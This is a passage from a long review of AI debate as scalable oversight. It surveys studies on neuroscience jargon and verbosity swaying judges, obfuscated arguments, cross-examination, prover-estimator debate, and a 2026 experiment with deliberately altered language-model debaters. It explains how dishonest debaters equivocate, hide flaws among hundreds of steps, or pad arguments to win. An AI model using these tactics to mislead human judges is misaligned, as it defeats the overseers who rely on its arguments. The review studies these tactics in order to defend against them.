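| Good or bad explanation | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 |
| Long or short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 |

Length and neuroscience independently raised scores, so an explanation with both gained about 0.45 points. Quality had a larger effect than both combined. On average, a long, bad explanation with neuroscience would still have scored about a quarter of a point below a short, good one without it.

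### Choosing between two explanations

In their second study, Weisberg and colleagues showed 130 undergraduates and 130 online workers a good and a bad explanation of the same finding, side by side. Participants chose the more satisfying one or said the two were equally satisfying. Someone guessing at random among the three options would pick the good explanation a third of the time.

| Which explanations mentioned the brain | Good explanation chosen |
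|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

This is the closest of these experiments to judging a debate. Participants read two rival explanations and choose between them, and the researchers have decided in advance which choice is right. The experiment also tests what happens when only one side mentions the brain. Participants then chose correctly 11.8 percentage points less often than when neither side did. When both sides mentioned the brain, people chose at least as well as when neither did, which supports the idea that the advantages cancel when both debaters inflate their arguments equally. The apparent improvement from 63.5% to 72.0% may be due to chance, because Weisberg and colleagues tested each of these conditions only against the mixed one.

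They did not include a condition in which only the good explanation mentioned the brain, and this affects how worrying the 11.8-point drop is. People were right 63.5% of the time with plain explanations and 51.7% of the time when only the bad explanation mentioned the brain. These correspond to z-scores of 0.35 and 0.04, a difference of about 0.3. If brain talk helps a good explanation by the same amount, adding it only to the good side would raise the z-score to 0.65, or about 74% correct. If brain talk appeared on only one side at a time, and equally often on each, people would then be right about 63% of the time on average, almost the same as with plain explanations. This estimate is rough because it counts "both are equal" as an ordinary wrong answer, but it suggests that the harm depends heavily on which side uses the technical language. In an AI debate, the side with the wrong answer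 may need such language more, because it has no good explanation to offer.

Most of the drop came from the undergraduates. Among the online workers, choices in the mixed condition did not differ reliably from those between two plain explanations (p = 0.59). Where at least one explanation contained neuroscience, 58% of the reasons participants wrote down for their choices mentioned the brain or repeated a neuroscience term, and 84% of those counted it in the explanation's favour. One participant wrote that "brain scans and timing seem more accurate". These readers noticed the brain talk and openly used it as evidence, much as Kruglanski and Thompson's single-route theory would predict.

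The task was much easier than a real debate in one respect, because the bad explanations were empty rather than false and nobody had to detect a wrong claim about the world. But it was also harder, because no opponent pointed out that mentioning the frontal lobes explained nothing. One online worker noticed this without help and dismissed the explanation as "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

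### How large the effect is

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants. On average, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations by a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.25). If ratings are normally distributed, a random reader of the version with neuroscience would give a higher rating than a random reader of the plain version about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the neuroscience had no effect.

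The true average is probably smaller, because Bennett and McLaughlin found signs of publication bias, where studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Results also varied widely, with a prediction interval (the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall) of −0.22 to 0.72. Some ways of adding neuroscience may therefore have no effect or the opposite effect.

Two of their comparisons have opposite implications for debate. The effect was stronger when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience, as a judge would if only one debater used it. But it was weaker when the measure was mock jurors' verdicts or ratings of how convincing something was, rather than how satisfied people felt or how well they thought they understood. A debate judge has to give a verdict, so the satisfaction ratings that make up much of this literature probably overstate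 the problem in debate. They may be a better guide to the ratings used in RLHF. According to a summary of the published article, *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2023), the effects do not lead to objective changes in understanding.

Brain images have influenced readers less than brain talk has. In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that readers rated the reasoning in a neuroscience article more highly when it came with a brain scan than when it came with a bar chart. The comparison was not quite fair, because the scan showed where in a region the activity fell, while the bar chart showed only how much there was. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined McCabe and Castel's data with ten new experiments and concluded that a brain image has little or no effect on whether people accept an article's conclusion. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that a scan added only 0.05 points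 to an explanation that already mentioned the brain. According to a commentary from the radio station KNKX (2013), which cites experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues, images may still have an effect when they are prominent and readers have little else to judge by.

The written version has held up better in replications, though not always in the same form. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) report how 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen rated explanations of the curse of knowledge between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to 2, brain talk lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one (−0.04 without it, 0.07 with it). Brain talk therefore made students worse at telling the two apart, mainly because they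 rated the good explanation lower. Results varied widely between classes, and the overall pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

Väth and colleagues then ran a preregistered online study in which 430 people rated explanations of 18 findings. Brain talk raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. As in the experiments of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, its effect did not differ significantly between good and bad explanations. Ratings also varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations. An experiment with only a few topics, such as the side-by-side study, which used four, may therefore give a misleading estimate of the effect's general size.

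### Why irrelevant science persuades

Readers may admire what they cannot follow. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber called this the "guru effect" in 2010. Readers who already trust an author may assume an obscure passage is deep, when they might have blamed a less respected writer for being unclear. Eriksson suggests that something like this could explain the appeal of his equation. The guru effect could also influence people supervising an AI system they know is more capable than they are, because they would often have good reason to think a passage they don't understand is correct.

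If explanations persuaded people by being hard to understand, harder vocabulary should make them more persuasive. Weisberg and colleagues tested this in their third study. Some participants read explanations that mentioned "brain scans" and a "visual area", while others read about "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". Both versions received an average rating of 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations that did not mention the brain. Jargon did no better than plain references to the brain, which is a reason not to assume that the jargon Liu and colleagues added to AI debates had an effect.

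The result is weaker evidence on whether plain brain talk helped. The ratings without neuroscience came from participants in the first study, who had not been asked to justify their answers, and the researchers had not removed inattentive people from that group as they did in the third study. The comparison between jargon and plain wording avoids this problem because both groups were in the same study. That comparison makes the guru effect a poor explanation for brain talk, most of which readers could understand, though it could still explain the effect of equations.

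A second explanation is that people like accounts of how something works at a lower level, such as psychology in terms of the brain or biology in terms of chemistry. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, using findings from physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience, psychology and social science. They added irrelevant material to some explanations, drawn from the next science down or, for physics, from smaller parts and more basic forces. They kept all versions of an explanation within four words of each other in length. Explanations with the added material had an average rating of 1.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.04 for those without it. The difference between good and bad explanations was much larger, with average ratings of 1.76 and 0.53.

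The support was weaker for individual sciences. The gain was statistically significant only for psychology, and in social science the lower-level material went with lower ratings. Later attempts to repeat the general effect have failed. *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records a student project that found no significant effect of lower-level material (p = 0.376). That project is weak evidence, because it also failed to find a significant difference between good and bad explanations (p = 0.062), which had been very large in the original. Stronger evidence comes from three preregistered experiments in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025), which did not reproduce the effect even with similar and sometimes identical materials and procedures. Wilson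 and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker than people thought and may be changing over time.

The prestige of science does not fully explain the pattern either. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues compared brain talk with irrelevant remarks from genetics, physics, computing and other "hard" sciences. Brain talk raised ratings of psychological explanations by 0.33 points more than these remarks did, while the remarks raised ratings by only 0.20 points more than irrelevant social science. The researchers think that people believe the brain drives the mind, so mentioning it seems to supply a cause. On this view, technical language persuades only if it looks like the right kind of cause for the question. A remark about genes would do little to make an answer about memory more convincing, though it might help an answer about inherited disease.

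Readers may also assume that a sentence is there because it is relevant, and work out the connection themselves. People seem to credit explanations for material that adds no understanding. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier findings that people prefer explanations that give the phenomenon an empty label. Weisberg and colleagues noticed that neuroscience had stronger effects when the wording tied it to the outcome, as in a claim that the parietal lobe "governed" babies' expectations. It had little effect in one item that put the brain remark in a separate sentence. Several participants complained that this explanation left out what the frontal lobe had to do with the finding.

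However, separating the remark from the explanation is not enough to protect readers. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues always put the remark in its own sentence at the end and still found a clear effect, of 0.88 points in their first experiment and 0.48 in their second.

The connection that readers make may sometimes be a good one. For example, one finding that Hopkins and colleagues used was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when other males are nearby. The good explanation is that the lizards are defending territory against rivals. The bad one is only that they are looking for mates and that males often bob their heads in the mating season. The researchers added to both explanations that aggressive behaviour goes with high testosterone. In the bad version, this is the first mention of aggression, so it gives an alert reader a hint of the real answer. Experts had checked that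 the added material explained nothing new, but in this example a higher rating for the bad version would be somewhat reasonable.

### How far expertise protects

Eriksson's scientists and mathematicians gave the nonsense equation no credit, and the neuroscientists in the 2008 study were not misled by brain talk. Väth and colleagues also found that brain talk was less persuasive to people with more expertise. They compared six levels, from people without a high school diploma to lecturers and professors in neuroscience. In their fitted model, the advantage of brain talk disappears at around the level of a degree in natural science. Experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained brain talk.

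General research experience and reasoning ability did not help as much. In Eriksson's experiment, people who had read more than a hundred research reports favoured the equation at least as strongly as those who had read between ten and a hundred. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave students tests of logical reasoning and puzzles that reward careful thought over quick intuition. In two of the three experiments for which they compared these scores, better reasoners were generally better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but they were not consistently less impressed by brain talk in any of the three. This fits the earlier persuasion research, where knowing the subject seemed to help readers more than enjoying effortful thought.

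A little training may even make people easier to sway. In the side-by-side study, undergraduates from a psychology participant pool were more swayed than online workers about twice their age. Weisberg and colleagues suggest that students who are learning what different parts of the brain do may give more weight to any mention of them. The two groups differed in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the gap.

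Even for experts, the evidence of protection is mostly correlational, because people were not randomly assigned to mathematical training. Eriksson acknowledges that something other than training could explain the difference between fields. If training does explain it, it probably helps people see that the added material is irrelevant, which would protect them only in subjects they know. A mathematician judging an argument about bacterial toxins might recognise a meaningless equation at once and still be impressed by the name of an enzyme. Judges in scalable oversight will also often assess arguments outside their expertise.

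Resisting irrelevant science is also a different skill from recognising a bad explanation. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a wider gap than Hopkins and colleagues had found among students and online workers. But in their own online study, Väth and colleagues found that experts did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones significantly better than other people did. Some experts with years of academic experience gave two or three points out of a possible three to explanations that only restated the finding.

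## Arguments too long to check

The long message in the 1985 experiment on preserving the environment was only about 480 words, so a student who ignored its length could have checked all of it. But AI systems can write arguments with hundreds of steps. Even a judge with no bias towards length or jargon has to decide whether to believe such an argument after checking a small part of it, so teaching judges to ignore surface features doesn't solve this problem.

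### One false step in two hundred

Suppose an argument's conclusion depends on all 200 of its steps, and one of them is false. A judge with time to inspect only five steps, chosen at random, has a 2.5% chance (5 in 200) of inspecting the false one. For an even chance, the judge would have to inspect 100 steps. These figures assume that the judge always recognises a false step, so real judges would probably do worse.

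Debate is supposed to help here because an opponent who knows which step is false can point to it, leaving the judge one step to check instead of 200. In the prime-counting example that Irving and colleagues used, Bob can always say which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Their result that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE likewise assumes optimal play, in which debaters never miss a flaw. But if Bob knows only that the conclusion is wrong, he can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent of a sound argument could say the same.

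Checking steps one at a time can also make a judge too confident in the whole argument. If an argument has 200 independent steps, each 99% likely to be true, any step the judge looks at will seem safe, but the chance that all of them are true is about 13% (0.99^200).

This calculation depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. If they all rest on the same data and are either all true or all false, the chance that they are all true is 99%. If a judge instead knows that exactly one step is false but can't tell which, the judge should give each step a 99.5% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. A judge therefore needs to know how errors in different steps are related, as well as how likely each one is. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no good way of combining correlated evidence.

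Insisting on short arguments would rule out much of what AI systems know. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a system may reach an answer by a short computation that people can't judge, and an argument they could judge may be far too long to write out. Human experts have a milder form of this problem. A physicist may see an answer quickly using concepts that would take pages to justify to a layperson.

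### Ambiguous wording and cross-examination

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued for different answers, one of them honestly, and a judge who found the puzzle confusing had to pick the right answer. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

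The team's early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team therefore structured the debates. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's claims, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. The judge decided the debate on the narrow disagreement left at the end.

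Once debaters had to defend specific claims, they could still win by being vague about what the claims meant. In a simplified version of one of the team's examples, a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If the opponent challenges the second count, the debater says "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent objects that this counts 5 twice, the debater says "between" excludes 5.

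An honest debater can ask what a word like "between" means, but a 250-character limit on the whole argument leaves no room to clear up every term. In a debate about an iceberg with trapped air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. Displacement does not increase if "the iceberg" means the ice together with the air. It does increase if the phrase means the ice alone, but that doesn't show that the tub overflows. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack. The judge could not simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too.

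The team's answer was cross-examination, which works as follows:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later on, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked.
3. If copies keep giving the same answer, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. If their answers differ, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

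*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same idea in terms of erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Like the original result, this assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

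There is little practical evidence on cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues thought it helped, based on several examples, but gave no figures for its effect on judges. It is also hard to try with people because nobody can save a copy of a person. One substitute is to go back and replay the debate whenever a debater gives an answer the opponent did not expect, which requires good faith on both sides. Another is to ask a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. UK AISI notes that more recent human experiments, including the one by Michael and colleagues, have not used cross-examination, and lists replicating its benefit as an open problem.

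A trial with language models should be simpler because they are easy to copy, but no published one seems to isolate the effect of cross-examination. Researchers can reduce ambiguity more easily by fixing each side's position in advance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns one debater a specific true statement and the other a specific false one. This makes it harder for the debaters to drift towards the same position in different words, but either can still use vague terms in their arguments.

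### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination works by making debaters commit to what they mean. It doesn't help when a dishonest debater's argument is clear but the debater doesn't know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people could often build such arguments, called obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of the many steps is at fault. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

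The dishonest debater needs little knowledge to use their strategy. The debater picks a relevant claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, asserts it, and argues that it supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater has either a true claim to defend or a collection of substantial false claims from which almost anything follows.

A version in formal logic shows why nobody can find the flaw. Let F be the false conclusion and A an unrelated statement that is as likely to be true as false. The debater makes two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false but the second is true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but nobody can tell which without finding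 out whether A is true. The debater can then support each claim with two more in a similar way, which leaves one false claim among four. After eight rounds there are 256 claims with only one of them false, so each is 99.6% likely to be true.

In another of their examples, the question is whether a very large number called RSA-2048 has any prime factors (other than itself). The honest debater cites a test showing that it does, without finding them, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors. The security of a widely used encryption system depends on that being too hard to do. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater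 could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the test.

The physics arguments worried the researchers more. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and these arguments had no feature that would let a judge distinguish them from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two that the researchers published had around 30 claims each, even with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

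This finding concerns what skilled debaters can construct. Barnes and Christiano did not measure how often such arguments make judges choose the wrong answer, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But if they are right that the two kinds of argument look alike, the judge's discriminability (d′) for long arguments is close to zero. The judge can then choose only a criterion, either to believe or to disbelieve long arguments that nobody has refuted.

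Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only what the honest debater has the computing power to verify. In complexity terms, this shrinks what debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, roughly the class of problems with a proof short enough to write out and check in full. They note that both debaters might as well then write out their entire proofs and let a model trained to imitate a human checker look for mistakes.

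A judge could also decline to pick a winner. The AI developer Anthropic drew up a plan with researchers at New York University in which a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This spares the judge from choosing between two impenetrable arguments, but it leaves true conclusions unconfirmed when no shorter argument supports them.

### Prover-estimator debate

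Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the opponent has to do. Instead of finding the false step, the opponent only has to be reasonable about how likely each step is to be false. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is that the correct answer is yes.
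2. Alice breaks her argument into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including for how they might be true or false together.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and Bob gives new probabilities. If these imply a different figure from the one he gave before, Alice gains in proportion to the gap if she called its direction correctly, and loses if she didn't.
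5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last subclaim, and the same rule compares Bob's probability with the human's answer.

Alice now gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument. Suppose she splits her claim into four, then splits one of those into four, and so on for four rounds, hiding one false claim among 256. Neither she nor Bob can find it, so he gives the last subclaim a 255/256 probability of being true. If Alice bets that this is too low, she gains 1/256 of a point when the subclaim is true and loses 255/256 of a point when it is false, which happens one time in 256, so her average gain is zero. Her only remaining reward comes at the start, for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the original answer. If his estimates are good, she earns the most by answering correctly.

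But a dishonest Bob can exploit the same rule against an honest Alice. Suppose all 200 steps of her argument are true, and Bob claims that exactly one is false but that he can't say which. He gives each step a 99.5% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. Whichever step Alice picks, she can show only that his estimate was off by half a percentage point, even though he was completely wrong about the conclusion.

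Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest Alice has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, someone would have to discredit one sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Bob can therefore be completely wrong about the conclusion only if he is wrong by about 25 percentage points on some of the studies, and Alice can expose an error that large. This gives the argument a ρ of 4, compared with 200 for the chain of 200 steps.

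If ρ is small and Alice can answer the subclaims correctly, honesty guarantees her a positive average reward, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her reward and requires computing power comparable to hers. This limit holds whether or not her argument is stable. A fragile argument therefore makes the protocol less useful, since an honest Alice with no stable argument may lose even though she is right, but it doesn't make the protocol less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the strict criterion for arguments that a judge can't tell apart.

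Many mathematical proofs would fail this test because a single false step invalidates them, so the paper suggests machine-checked proof for those and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any one of them. Each extra subclaim in a round multiplies the computation Bob needs by more than eight, so Alice has to spread a long argument over many rounds.

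The main theorem has needed repair since 2025 because the original definition of stability was faulty. Chen, Li and Xun, now co-authors, found and corrected the mistake. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then win outright by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that one.

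In the studies example, if Alice falsely claims that two thirds support her, at least a quarter of the studies she cites must not support her, so checking one at random has at least a 25% chance of catching her. If she claims a majority of 50 out of 99, Bob would have to check all 50, so she loses for making such a fragile claim. Over three rounds with ρ = 4, Bob catches a false answer on average in at least one of every 64 debates. With 99 subclaims in each round, checking everything would mean reviewing about 970,000 final claims.

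This version guarantees that Bob is likely to catch any individual false answer if they repeat the debate often enough, and he doesn't have to tailor his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, learning about it only by asking questions. For a chain of 200 steps, their bound means that a checker who asks five questions can be at most 2.5 percentage points more likely to accept a sound chain than some unsound one, which is no better than inspecting five steps at random. Cleverer debate rules can't get around this limit unless the opponent has another way to find the flaw.

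The one attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate did not get far enough to test the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to argue about reading-comprehension questions, while larger models judged the final claims. In the main experiment, with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly below zero, and training hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

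Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, because rules that reward honesty in theory may not give models a signal they can learn from. They may be right, but the models in their experiment struggled to break down an argument at all, so weak models could also explain the results. Guan and Hou also used short debates and planted no hidden flaws, so it is still unknown whether the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments in practice. UK AISI's agenda lists a trial with human participants as an open problem.

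### When the human answer is wrong

All of these guarantees rely on the human answers at the end of a debate. Asking several people and taking the majority answer removes most random mistakes, but mistakes that people share are harder to remove. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to such systematic errors.

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* sketches a debate protocol that would tolerate a few human errors. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, ε, but not that anyone knows which ones. Alice's opponent, Bob, chooses a rule that marks the human answers to at most a share ε of questions as unreliable, and he may replace those answers with whatever he likes. Alice can win only if her argument still holds after the replacements. If Bob could overturn 1% of the answers in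 a debate about 300 studies, 200 of which support a drug, he could discredit three studies and a majority would still support it. If Alice's argument were instead a chain of 200 steps, he could overturn two, and overturning just one would break the argument.

The proposal runs into difficulty because ε has to be a share of some particular set of questions. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters might steer nearly every debate towards questions in that 1%. Developers could instead measure ε on the questions that debates end with, which they can observe. But they would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about those questions, however strange they are.

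Bob's rule is also too large to write down, so the proposal uses a saved copy of Bob, as in cross-examination, to determine whether he would reject a given answer. Random sampling checks that he doesn't reject too many answers. Bob must have worked out a great deal in advance for this to work. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how much of it would hold for real debaters.

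Someone would still have to choose ε without knowing the right answers. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal was to compare ordinary human answers with those of expert teams who have more time. Another was to raise ε until the protocol starts to block useful work, then lower it a little. UK AISI has also discussed a protocol that would report uncertainty whenever a small set of human errors could reverse the result.

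A human preference for long or technical answers would be hard for any of these schemes to handle. They assume that humans err on only a small share of questions, but a debater can add padding or jargon to an answer on any subject. If that is enough to change the human's verdict, the error rate depends on how the debaters write, and training could push it well above the ε the developers chose.

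## People judging AI debates

Padding and jargon would matter much less in a debate if the opponent's reply cancelled their appeal. Most of the experiments on extra reasons and neuroscience language didn't test this, because nobody answered the inflated message. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues included an opponent. They had language models argue over who had committed a minor crime, changed how one side argued, and asked people who had not read the story to pick the culprit.

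### Sixty-eight debates about four crimes

The crimes come from four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Each side gives an account of the facts, then an accusation, then a rebuttal. The debaters may interpret the facts freely but may not invent any. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One side correctly accuses a guest called Fiona, whose pointed heels would have left marks in the bedroom carpet, and the other accuses a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets.

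For each story, Liu and colleagues generated one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side argues differently, for 68 debates in all. They altered the arguments in four ways. The verbose debater writes more and adds a second supporting reason. The debater who uses jargon describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language, so a witness's slip about timing becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency". The anchoring debater keeps returning to one early point and asks the judge to weigh everything else against it. The fallacious debater relies on faulty reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible. Only the jargon is purely a surface feature, because a fallacy makes an argument less sound and an extra reason may make it stronger.

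Liu and colleagues applied each alteration equally often to the culprit's accuser and the innocent suspect's accuser, so that they could separate the effect of the alteration from the effect of the truth. They recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the right culprit.

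### An average shift of 8.6 points

The first speaker's side was chosen by 66.9% of judges when it had the altered speeches and by 49.7% when the second speaker's side had them. Half of this gap is the average shift towards the altered side, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues had registered the prediction in advance.

| Alteration | Judges | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
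|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single alteration had a statistically significant effect. The differences among the four estimates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.96), so verbosity's place at the top of the table means little. The experiment supports the claim that these alterations sway judges on average, but it does not establish that length or jargon individually does.

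In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker's side. Measured against that baseline, altering the first speaker's speeches brought no visible benefit to that side, while altering the second speaker's speeches gained the second speaker's side about 21 points. The two results average to the same 8.6 points. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the true figure for them could easily be 10 points higher or lower, and the imbalance may be due to chance. If it is real, a debater who is already ahead gains little from these techniques.

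Liu and colleagues also selected the altered debates for their effect. They had six language models judge each one and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated another version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of alterations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and ordinary padding may have less effect. This selection is not unrealistic, though, since training a debater would also favour arguments that win.

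The extra reasons in the verbose speeches may also deserve some weight. For example, Fiona's accuser can add that Fiona had a purse in which to hide the necklace, and that her trip to the restroom near the bedroom gave her a chance to take it.

Liu and colleagues regenerated only the altered side's accusation and rebuttal and reused the other side's speeches from the plain debate, so the opponent never reacted to the changes. This is the most important limit on what the study shows about whether an opponent helps. Nobody answered the verbose debater's extra reason or told the judge that a "localized temporal inconsistency" was just a mistake about the time. The shift persisted when the opponent contested the accusation but ignored its wording. An opponent who could reply to the wording might reduce the shift, or might draw more attention to the jargon.

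The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it cannot show whether these alterations would have moved judges further without an opponent. No debate had both sides altered, so the experiment did not test whether the advantages would cancel out. The 369 participants judged cases from only four stories. The confidence interval comes from resampling individual judges, so it does not reflect how much the shift might vary between stories.

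### Few judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed any bias in how the debaters argued. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55.2% said yes, compared with 48.6% of those who had read a plain one. Treating these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.17, so the judges could barely tell altered debates from plain ones.

Only 88 of the 297 people who judged altered debates correctly identified the altered side, and only 33 also identified the kind of alteration. Verbosity was the easiest to recognise. About 21% of the people who judged debates altered this way identified both the side and the kind of alteration, compared with about 8% for each of the other kinds.

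The 88 judges who identified the altered side were less likely to have chosen it (48%, compared with 63% of the other judges). Noticing the alteration may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdict, so judges who had already rejected a debater's case may have been readier to call that debater biased. Judges who were familiar with the technique used in their debate chose the altered side as often as those who were not.

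Identifying the altered side was not associated with better verdicts either. Judges who identified it were right 52% of the time, and the other judges 51%. This is expected, because the altered side was telling the truth in half of the debates, so a judge who distrusts padding will reject some padded truths as well as some padded lies. Distrusting padding improves accuracy only if liars pad more than honest debaters do.

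Relying on physical evidence did not obviously protect judges from the alterations. Of the 242 people whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Much of this difference comes from the necklace story, where the heel marks were the decisive clue. But in altered debates, judges who relied on physical evidence chose the altered side 69% of the time. A padded speech can contain a genuine clue, so a judge can be swayed by both the clue and the padding.

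### From shifted verdicts to wrong ones

Suppose judges are right in 60% of debates when both sides argue plainly, and a surface feature shifts verdicts by 8.6 points. The effect on accuracy depends on who uses the feature.

| Who uses the feature | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 60% |
| Only the side with the wrong answer | 51.4% |
| Only the side with the right answer | 68.6% |
| One side, equally often right and wrong | 60% on average |

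The experiment's results match the last row. Its published counts imply that judges named the culprit in 51.4% of the plain debates and 51.5% of the altered ones. The alterations changed many verdicts but left the overall error rate almost the same.

In practice both sides may use a feature, but not equally often. If the wrong side pads in 60% of debates and the right side in 40%, the 20-point difference lowers accuracy by a fifth of 8.6 points, or about 1.7 points, to 58.3%. This assumes that padding on both sides cancels out, as brain talk seemed to do when people chose between two explanations.

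The 8.6-point estimate is uncertain. If only the wrong side uses the feature, the confidence interval allows the judge's accuracy to fall to anywhere from 57.1%, a small loss, to 45.8%, which is worse than chance.

The loss of accuracy should be smaller where judges have stronger grounds for their verdicts. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, an alteration multiplies the odds of a verdict by a fixed factor, which changes fewer verdicts when most judges already agree. A feature that lowers accuracy from 60% to about 51% would, in this model, lower it from 84% to about 78%. The judges in this experiment were close to guessing, so a small influence could change the verdicts of many of them. A judge who knows that the bacterial toxin survives reheating is less likely to be impressed by the phrase "thermal treatment".

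### How much an opponent helps

Liu and colleagues did not measure whether debate was better than having no opponent. Earlier experiments did, but they did not vary how the debaters wrote. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, recount that in the first attempts, people debated questions about long stories for one or two turns, and this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

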